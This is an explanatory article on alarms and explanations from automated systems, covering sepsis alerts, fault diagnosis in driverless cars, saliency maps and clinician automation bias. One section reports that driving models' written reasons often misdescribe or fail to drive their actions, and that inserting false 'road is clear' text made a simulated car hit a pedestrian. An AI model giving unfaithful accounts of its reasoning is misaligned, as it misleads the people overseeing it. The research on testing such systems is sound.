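TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, had a much better reception. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and five hospitals used it over two years. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with clinicians who used TREWS, reports that the system screened 469,419 hospital visits, raised 31,591 alerts and caught 82 percent of the sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89 percent of the alerts, 53 percent within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Older tools usually have an adoption rate of about 10 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts*.

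Several features of TREWS may explain the difference. Its software accounts for other illnesses that resemble sepsis, and one hospital's version, at the clinicians' request, raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble. Both features should reduce false alarms. Nurses and intensive-care doctors also helped design TREWS. Mirugwe considers this a major reason for its success, but notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

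The 38 percent figure is based on the opinions of clinicians who had just read the alert and might have been swayed by it, and it excludes alerts that nobody evaluated. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

Mirugwe also cites a study that found fewer deaths and shorter organ failure with TREWS. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. It did not assign patients to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how obvious their illness was.

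The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version in April 2026 after a test on 7,732 hospital visits, with physicians reviewing the possible sepsis cases afterwards. The software flagged 185 of the 233 visits with sepsis (79.4 percent) and 784 of the 7,499 without, so 19 percent of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Many patients received more than one flag. Of the 1,895 flags, 11.7 percent were true, meaning they came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. The detection rate fell short of the study's target, but the FDA accepted the evidence as a whole.

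### What newer versions achieve

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Three evaluations from 2026 test it on many patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each with a retrained model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a retrained model silently on 198,494 visits, so no clinician saw its scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same with the standard model on 31,951 hospital stays. The results per visit or stay are:

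| Evaluation | Sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value | Flagged patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version (2021) | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Wong and colleagues | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had a positive predictive value of only 7 to 14 percent in Wong and colleagues' comparison at the same sensitivity. But most patients the new version flags still do not have sepsis, largely because sepsis is uncommon. The hospital with the best AUROC, 0.92, had a positive predictive value of 20 percent. Another hospital had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a positive predictive value of 26 percent, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

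Positive predictive value also depends on how a true case is defined. Dutta and colleagues found a value of 11.4 percent with one standard definition of sepsis, which 2.9 percent of patients met, and 6.8 percent with a stricter definition, which 1.2 percent met.

These figures also count each patient once, whereas staff may receive repeated alerts about the same person. Tuttle and colleagues also assessed every prediction separately, counting it as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours. The positive predictive value then fell to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues used a similar count with a 12-hour limit and reported 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught.

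Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the positive predictive value stayed low. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is little better than guessing. They suspect that an early false alert often silenced a later true one.

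### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels that indicate how likely the danger is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. The monitor in the threshold table could show a "warning" for scores above 3.72 and a "caution" for scores between 2.33 and 3.72. In a million decisions, it would give about 180 warnings, 45 percent of them true, and about 9,900 cautions, 17 of them true. An operator could respond to every warning immediately and check cautions when there was time.

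The evidence for graded alarms comes mainly from laboratory work. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, 2014) compared graded and ordinary alarms while people did a second task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better at both tasks. Checking the underlying data improved their response to alarms with either system, but it hurt their performance on the second task only with ordinary alarms.

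However, three levels of alert worked no better than two in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (2007), where student pilots steered while an alert warned of possible collisions with other aircraft. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them when grading alerts helps. Neither reproduced months of working with real alarms, most of them false.

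In the example, only one caution in about 600 is true, so operators would probably learn to ignore cautions and miss the 17 of 100 failures that trigger them. The alarm levels also have to mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a "high risk" band that suited one system could be badly wrong for the other.

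The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a graded device already on the market, avoids part of the problem because it is used on patients with a higher base rate of sepsis. It sorts patients into four risk categories, but only after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. A larger share of its high scores should therefore be correct than if it screened everyone. However, it cannot detect sepsis in patients whom no clinician suspects of having it.

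### When false alarms are worth answering

"Missing a single case is catastrophic," an executive of Bayesian Health said in a company press release, quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. If so, a hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms. Suppose that missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of checking an alarm, and that one alarm in a hundred is true. Ignoring 100 alarms would then be ten times as bad as checking them, so the operator should check every one, even though nearly all are false.

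Imperfect alerts may still save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. These hospitals may have improved their care in other ways at the same time, so the alerts may explain only part of the difference. Wickens and Colcombe also defended a low alert threshold. More false alerts made their pilots comply less but steer better, and systems prone to misses appeared harmful. This conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' result, perhaps because the students in that experiment had a gauge that took effort to check.

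The argument holds only while checking takes little staff time. At 25 alerts per true case and five minutes per check, a hospital spends about two hours of staff time on each case it finds, which seems reasonable for a life-threatening illness. But staff time is limited, and checking one patient takes a nurse away from others. Demand can also surge, as it did when driverless cars flooded remote workers with requests during a blackout in San Francisco.

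A quick check by a bedside nurse before a doctor is involved, as Wong and colleagues suggest, can reduce the number of false sepsis alarms that reach the doctor. Suppose 13 of 100 alerts are true, and the nurse recognises 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly passes on 10 percent of the others. The doctor would hear about 12 patients with sepsis and 9 without, so the positive predictive value would rise from 13 to 57 percent. This works only if the nurse notices things that the software doesn't, such as confusion or clammy skin. A nurse who reread the same laboratory results might repeat the software's mistakes.

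Drivers rarely have anyone to check alarms for them first, and looking up from a phone and judging a traffic scene may take all the time available. In a car, doubtful alarms are better left to the planning software, which can slow the car slightly and wait for the next image.

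## Can an alarm say correctly what went wrong?

Code 1202 was very unlikely to misidentify its cause, because the program that ran out of core sets also raised the alarm. A neural network has no line of code that runs only when it mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle. To make an alarm name the fault, engineers can diagnose the system from outside, by checking its parts against each other and against general knowledge, or they can try to get the reasons from the network itself. Both approaches can produce explanations that are fluent but wrong.

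### Checking outputs against common sense

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, proposed putting a reasonableness monitor around each part of a machine that engineers cannot inspect. The monitor receives the part's output as a short description, such as "a mailbox crosses the street", and works in four steps:

1. It splits the description into an actor, an action and an object.
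2. It looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and matches it to one of a few basic types of action. "Cross" is a kind of moving.
3. It applies the rules for that type. Only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves.
4. It looks up the actor. A mailbox is none of these, so the monitor judges the description unreasonable and generates a sentence that cites the broken rule.

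Context can change the result. If the mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane, the monitor treats the action as pushing rather than moving and accepts it, because a storm can push a mailbox.

Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions to test the monitor, half of them unreasonable, and it misjudged 18. Gaps and oddities in ConceptNet caused 14 of these errors. In one case, the database correctly listed a hamburger as food but wrongly listed food as an animal. The monitor reasoned validly from these entries and classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable, with the explanation that it "is an animal that can move on its own". The monitor made no mistakes on 24 driving plans, such as going at a yellow light, but a small set of traffic rules covered all 24.

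Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 of the explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings do not measure whether an explanation is correct, since someone who knew nothing about hamburgers might have found the hamburger explanation convincing too.

The monitor can only catch outputs that are absurd in themselves. If a car's network misses a pedestrian and outputs "empty road", the monitor won't catch the error because the description is reasonable. Gilpin notes the same problem with photo captions, which can describe a sensible scene that is not the one in the picture.

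### When the parts of a car disagree

Gilpin's larger design, also called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), deals with conflicts between parts. In its simplified model of a car, one monitor checks the vision software, another checks the lidar, and a third checks the brakes, steering and power. Each monitor outputs a judgement and the reasons for it, written as short statements such as "object 4 is large" that other programs can process.

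A program called the explanation synthesizer then tests these statements against a ranked list of priorities. Passenger safety comes first, and Gilpin defines it with two rules:

passenger is safe = speed and direction are steady, and there is no threat

threat = an object that is moving, nearby and large

The synthesizer arranges the statements in an argument tree, with the goal at the top and everything that must be true to meet it underneath. If a statement is false, the branch from that statement to the top explains why the goal failed. An engineer can also query the tree to check whether the conclusion would change without a particular piece of evidence.

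Gilpin tried ADE on a simulation of the Uber crash in Tempe. The vision monitor flagged the labels as unreasonable, because one object cannot be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. The lidar monitor classed its data, which showed a large object moving across the road, as reasonable. That object met the definition of a threat, so the synthesizer discounted the vision labels, relied on the lidar and recommended slowing down and veering. A message like this would cover what happened, why, and what to do. But the simulator could not show a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data and supplied the changing labels. The test shows that the rules can handle a crash whose cause was already known.

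A bigger test used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. Gilpin altered about half of the objects in each scene, by swapping their labels or changing their sizes, and ran three versions of the system:

| Version | Correct judgements | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every monitor's complaint | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
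| Synthesizer with the safety rules | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The synthesizer clearly helped, but these percentages are shares of all objects, and about half of the objects were labeled wrongly. A false-alarm figure of 4.8 percent therefore means the system flagged nearly a tenth of the correctly labeled objects. If only one label in 1,000 were wrong, by Bayes' rule only about 1 percent of the flagged labels would actually be wrong.

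One output from this test identified the fault correctly but included a response that could have killed someone. Gilpin had changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the system reported that the object was too tall for a cone. It then added, "Ignoring objects detected to the right," although the pedestrian was on the right.

The synthesizer may have two plausible explanations that call for different actions. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* suggests simulating what would follow from each and dropping the beliefs that lead to a collision. That would have helped with the traffic cone if the simulation still contained the object.

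### Finding the faulty part

Another way to find a fault is to compare modules that should agree. Antonante, Carlone and colleagues did this in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), using ideas from earlier work on computers that test one another. They represented the system as a diagnostic graph, with modules as points and the comparisons between them as lines.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each measure the distance to the car ahead. The camera and lidar give 20 metres, and the radar gives 35. The camera and lidar readings match, but the radar reading matches neither. If at most one sensor is faulty, it must be the radar. With only two sensors, the car could detect the disagreement but not tell which sensor was wrong. In the classical theory, identifying k faulty modules takes at least 2k + 1 modules, so that the working ones are in the majority.

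Comparisons over time can make up for a missing sensor. Suppose that the car has only a camera and a radar and is approaching a parked lorry at 10 metres per second, so the distance should shrink by one metre every tenth of a second:

| Time | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 21 m | 21 m |
| 0.1 s | 20 m | 35 m |
| 0.2 s | 19 m | 19 m |

If the camera's readings are consistent with each other and the radar's are not, the radar is probably at fault. Antonante, Carlone and colleagues tested their method on software that estimates a vehicle's position. In a later paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), they added probabilistic versions for cases where the comparisons are unreliable, and tested them on Baidu's self-driving software in a simulator.

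A majority of sensors can still be wrong. If fog makes both the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree and the graph singles out the radar, the only sensor that detected her. An alarm that named the radar as faulty would be worse than one that reported only a disagreement, because the driver or the planning software might ignore the one correct reading.

A monitor can also start from a list of suspected faults. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception software would output under each fault, then uses the robot's movements to make the predictions easier to tell apart.

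A surgeon could do something similar by hand. Suppose the surgeon touches a known landmark and the marker on the navigation screen is three millimetres off. If the tracker attached to the patient has slipped, the marker should stay off in the same direction when the surgeon turns the instrument in place. If the instrument is bent, the direction of the error should turn with it. The surgeon then knows whether to realign the system or change the instrument, which they could not tell from the first measurement alone.

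Different faults leave different traces, so one test rarely detects them all. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), comparing sensors works well for detecting a misaligned camera, and checking time stamps works well for software that delivers old or empty images. Faults that come and go also require longer monitoring. Few public recordings with labelled faults are available for testing these methods, so the paper offers 94 routines that insert faults into camera, lidar and radar data. Tests on such data measure only how well a monitor detects the kinds of fault that were inserted.

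A fault can also spread. A failing camera may lead the planning software to brake, and the braking then looks like the problem. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a method that sorts each odd behaviour in the recording of a failure into one of four classes: the source, a knock-on effect, an attempt to compensate, or a coincidence. This is useful for investigating a failure afterwards, but a driver would need the result before the crash.

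### Sufficient and necessary causes

Even when engineers know which module failed, they may not know which circumstances made it fail. Two papers from 2026 address this problem with actual causality, a theory about the causes of particular past events. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) studies a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the paper's program removes some of the obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash happens. The program doesn't need access to the network's internals.

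Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of explanation:

- **Sufficient:** a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- **Necessary:** a set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. If V is the set of all obstacles, and crash(S) means that the same crash happens when only the obstacles in S are on the track, the conditions are:

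S is sufficient if crash(S) is true

S is necessary if crash(V without S) is false

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it. Removing 1 and 3 together does, although these two could not cause the crash without the others. An engineer who wants more examples of a rare crash should keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary everything else. To prevent the crash, the engineer has to deal with both 1 and 3. The message "obstacle 3 caused the crash" would not give the engineer enough information for either task.

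The program also has to check whether a crash after a change is the same one. If the car now avoids obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 2, that is a different failure with its own explanation. Elimelech and colleagues exclude obstacles the car never observed, since these cannot have influenced the steering.

The explanations are short. For 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, Elimelech and colleagues found that a median of two to three obstacles was sufficient to explain a crash. Finding them takes a lot of computing, because the number of possible sets doubles with every added obstacle. With 15 obstacles, trying every set took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A faster search estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it, and tries the most responsible obstacles first. This cut the total to 399 runs.

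In the later paper, Yaacov and colleagues used necessary explanations to construct a similar scene without the crash. With a limit of 400 runs, this took from about seven minutes to nearly half an hour. The method is therefore for engineers to use after a crash, and they need a simulator that reproduces it. It also identifies causes in the surroundings, not in the software. Although a hospital cannot repeat a case with the disease removed from the patient, it can run its software again on an edited image.

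### Saliency maps and edited images

An explanation drawn from inside a network is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. It can easily be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful.

The saliency map is the best-known example in medicine. To make the simplest kind, software calculates for each pixel how much a slight change would alter the network's score, then colours the most influential areas. On a chest X-ray, the result might be a red patch over one lung.

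In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. A faithful map should then have changed completely. Simple gradient maps did change, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object. A radiologist could not have told these methods apart by looking at the original maps, because an outline of the right organ looks convincing whether or not it depends on what the network has learned.

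Even a faithful map shows only where the influential pixels are. A red patch over a lung could mean that the network responded to a tumour, a rib or a scar, and the doctor has to guess which.

To test a suspected cause with a counterfactual input, researchers change that feature of the input and check whether the output changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It found that they relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as the letters marking the patient's left or right side, and confirmed this by editing images, for example by swapping the markers between X-rays. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows that a feature affects the score. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and each edit must leave the rest of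 the image realistic.

### Written reasons in driving models

Some driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, write out their reasoning. They produce a sentence such as "slow down for the red light ahead", then a path for the next few seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's own account, calls this text a "Chain of Causation" and describes training that rewards agreement between the text and the path. Such a sentence could be a very good message for an operator, but only if it describes the scene correctly, matches what the car does, and helps determine the path.

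The descriptions are often wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 150 reasons from the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, and judged 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. The reasons were usually reliable for following another car (40 of 52) but not for changing lanes (16 of 42). The study chose scenes for variety, so 50 in 150 is not the error rate in ordinary driving.

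The car does not always follow a correct description. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match. Of these 26 paths, 27 percent were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the matching paths. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched paths were safe.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for the same model in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They selected scenes in which the model's text described a planned move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. For another model, AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset.

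Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured mismatches. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will end up on the right, and Manalu and colleagues would count this as a contradiction. *Drive the Thoughts* warns about this problem with raw coordinates, and its human judges could take the road into account. Its figure of 26 percent also covers all kinds of manoeuvre, many of them easier to follow than a sideways move. The rate of mismatches for sideways moves remains uncertain, but neither result would justify relying on the text to tell a passenger that the car is about to move left.

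Researchers can separately test whether the text influences the path by editing the text while keeping the camera images the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two designs this way in *VLADriveBench* and got opposite results.

The meaning of the text produced by the first model, ORION, evidently had little to do with its braking. When Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it on an empty road, the planned path became 0.44 metres shorter on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path by almost as much, 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION had seemed the more trustworthy of the two models because its text and actions usually agreed, but they agreed because both depended on the same images.

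Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted a false report of a car ahead, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the road. It always stopped for a stationary car in its lane, and without the false text it also stopped every time for the pedestrian.

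These experiments show a difficulty. The text can explain the car's behaviour only if it influences the path, but that influence also means a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how far the text can affect safety-critical decisions. They also caution that Alpamayo had not trained on images from their simulator and may therefore have relied more on its text than it would on a real road.

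The results of Manalu and colleagues support that caution. On real driving data, they replaced the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text with a different one, for example "nudge left" instead of "nudge right". This moved the path only about 19 percent as much as blanking out the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning. When the researchers erased objects from the images, the new texts no longer mentioned those objects, but the new paths did not always match the new decisions.

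### Training for faithful reasons

A model can drive better without giving better reasons for its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They tested Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after a further round of training. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its stated reason had not changed or had become worse.

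They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the path fits the decision. Using its scores as a reward improved faithfulness by 4 percent over the best existing method and by 18 percent over training for accurate paths alone. But this score measures consistency, and Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, calls faithfulness their central challenge.

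### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong reasons

An operator who receives an explanation could be in any of four situations:

| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | The car stops for a pedestrian and reports a pedestrian | The car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light |
| **Wrong action** | The car stops on a motorway and reports a stop sign, which the driver can see is on a billboard | The car pulls out in front of a cyclist and reports a clear lane |

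The top right case can do damage in two ways, though it seems harmless. A driver who sees that the light is green may override the car and drive at the pedestrian. In a hospital, the problem may go unnoticed. Suppose that software correctly flags pneumonia because of a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays, while the overlay highlights the lung. The doctors have good reason to trust the software, but it may start to make mistakes when the hospital changes its markers.

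Explanations are meant for the bottom left case, where the action is wrong but the operator learns enough to correct it. This works only if the explanation does not share the error that led to the action, or if the operator can spot the error in it, as with the billboard.

In the bottom right case, the explanation supports the mistake. The false "road is clear" text in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did this, and a monitor that compared the text with the path would not have raised an alarm.

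In *Drive the Thoughts*, 91 of the 100 reliable reasons came with a safe path and 9 with an unsafe one. In 7 of those 9 cases, the path contradicted the text, so comparing the two could have revealed the problem. In the other 2, the text was sound and the path followed it but was still unsafe. A driver who read only the text would have found nothing wrong in any of the 9 cases. The best experiments on whether people notice wrong explanations in practice come from medicine.

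### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

The software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. These figures come from a January 2024 report by Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change the software's response.

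The system detected that something had gone wrong, classified it and had a response ready, as Garman's notes did for code 1202. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side, but here it was disastrous because the classification was wrong and nothing checked it before the car acted. Bales had checked the alarm against other readings before he said "go". The Cruise car also had evidence that contradicted its classification. According to Exponent, one of its cameras had the woman's legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of them.

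A more accurate classifier would have made this crash less likely, but the choice of response matters as much. Suppose that moving the car with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane needlessly. By the rule used to set the braking threshold, the car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.001. An estimate that low is hardly justified when the software has just lost track of a pedestrian. The car should stay where it is and call for a person to check, whatever type of collision it has detected.

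## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Asking a person to check the software helps only if that person can tell when it is wrong. In hospitals, that person is usually a clinician, and explanations are supposed to make errors easier to spot. In experiments, explanations have sometimes improved clinicians' decisions when the model was right, but have done little to help them notice when it was wrong.

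### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might settle on pneumonia after seeing a high pneumonia score, when they would have diagnosed heart failure without the software. A doctor might also leave out a treatment because the software gave the disease a low score.

To measure the bias, researchers need to know how clinicians decide without any advice:

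loss from automation bias = accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice

If an experiment has only the second figure, a low accuracy might just mean that the cases were hard.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured this loss in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible.

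The clinicians judged two cases without a model, as a baseline, and six with a model's scores. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or older. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also received heat maps, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the score, while 231 received only the scores.

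Clinicians working alone were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, when they used the model. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heat maps to the biased model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

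These heat maps did contain evidence of the error. In an example from the University of Michigan, the biased model's map highlighted the bones and little of the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. So even an explanation that exposes a model's bad reasoning may not be enough for clinicians to catch the error. A coloured collarbone is a much less direct warning than the sentence "this score is based on the patient's age". Jabbour concluded that clinicians have to understand what a heat map is meant to convey as well as what it shows.

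The results still give a reason to show heat maps. If a share b of a model's outputs were as bad as those of the biased model, using it with heat maps would break even when:

4.4 × (1 − b) = 9.0 × b

This gives a b of about 0.33, compared with 0.20 for scores alone. Clinicians could therefore benefit on average from a model that shows heat maps, even if it were badly biased in a quarter of cases. But the benefit would come from the good outputs, and patients with bad outputs would still be worse off than if their doctors had worked without the model.

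### Boxes and typical examples

A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two other kinds of explanation in 2022. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays and then received advice, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in six cases and wrong in two. As an explanation, some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds, so the explanations may have been better than those real software would produce.

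| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong too, and the small difference between the explanations could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of this failure came from automation bias and how much from difficult X-rays.

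The team also measured "simple trust," its term for how quickly a physician's final diagnosis came to match the advice. Physicians who saw boxes accepted advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't rate the advice as more useful, though, so a hospital that asked its doctors about the two displays would probably have missed the effect.

Each piece of advice also came with a confidence score between 65 and 94 percent. The researchers chose the scores at random, so correct advice was no more likely to have a high score. The scores had no detectable effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnoses. But among physicians who received correct advice, radiologists benefited from a box when the score was low, while the other physicians benefited when it was high.

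### When the software withholds its answer

If explanations don't help clinicians catch wrong outputs, a hospital could use selective prediction, which hides the outputs that a monitor flags as unreliable and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually estimate its benefits by assuming that clinicians will decide these cases as they would have without the software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients again had respiratory failure, and the clinicians had to choose from antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician worked through three cases alone, then six with a model. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw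 the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. They had to confirm beforehand that this message expressed no opinion about the disease.

The results below cover only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or the monitor would have hidden it:

| | Alone | With wrong predictions | With predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
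| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions kept clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments, but they still omitted 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the disease was absent, despite having confirmed otherwise. The diagnoses still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the missing one.

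This matters for any device whose fallback is to refer a case to a clinician. The monitor in this experiment was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. Only about 11 percent of the hidden predictions were right. A real monitor would miss some errors, so clinicians would face both problems at once.

Practice with decision-support software might help. Clinicians who had used it before omitted 2 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, compared with 13 points for the rest. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in omissions was statistically significant. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed slightly to the overall result.

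### Mixed results elsewhere

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review that rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias, describes one of the more careful studies, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map, though the second gain could be chance. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians used software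 to recognise genetic syndromes from faces. They found its support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. If clinicians value an explanation mainly when they already agree with it, it is unlikely to help them catch many errors.

The format of a written explanation can matter too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists explanations written by large language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. Lists of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors routinely use such lists. This may be because a doctor can compare each step of an argument with the image, while a list offers several plausible answers and little to check them against.

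### Is the answer easier to check?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that clinicians should not rely on explanations to judge individual decisions. A heat map does not show exactly what the model responded to, so clinicians will tend to assume it was whatever a good doctor would have noticed. They argued that hospitals should rely instead on thorough testing on many kinds of patients, and that explanations are mainly useful to developers looking for faults in a model.

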